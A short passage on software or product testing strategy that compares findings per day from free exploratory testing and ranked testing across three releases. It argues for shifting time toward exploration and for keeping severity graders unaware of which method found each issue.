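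The team can adjust the share of time spent on free exploration as results come in. Suppose that over three releases, 12 days of free exploration produce three serious findings and 48 days of ranked testing produce four. That is one finding every four days for exploration and one every 12 days for ranked testing, which would justify a fifth or sixth day of exploration in the next release. Whoever judges how serious a finding is should not know which kind of testing produced it, because the people who drew up the ranking have an interest in how well it does.
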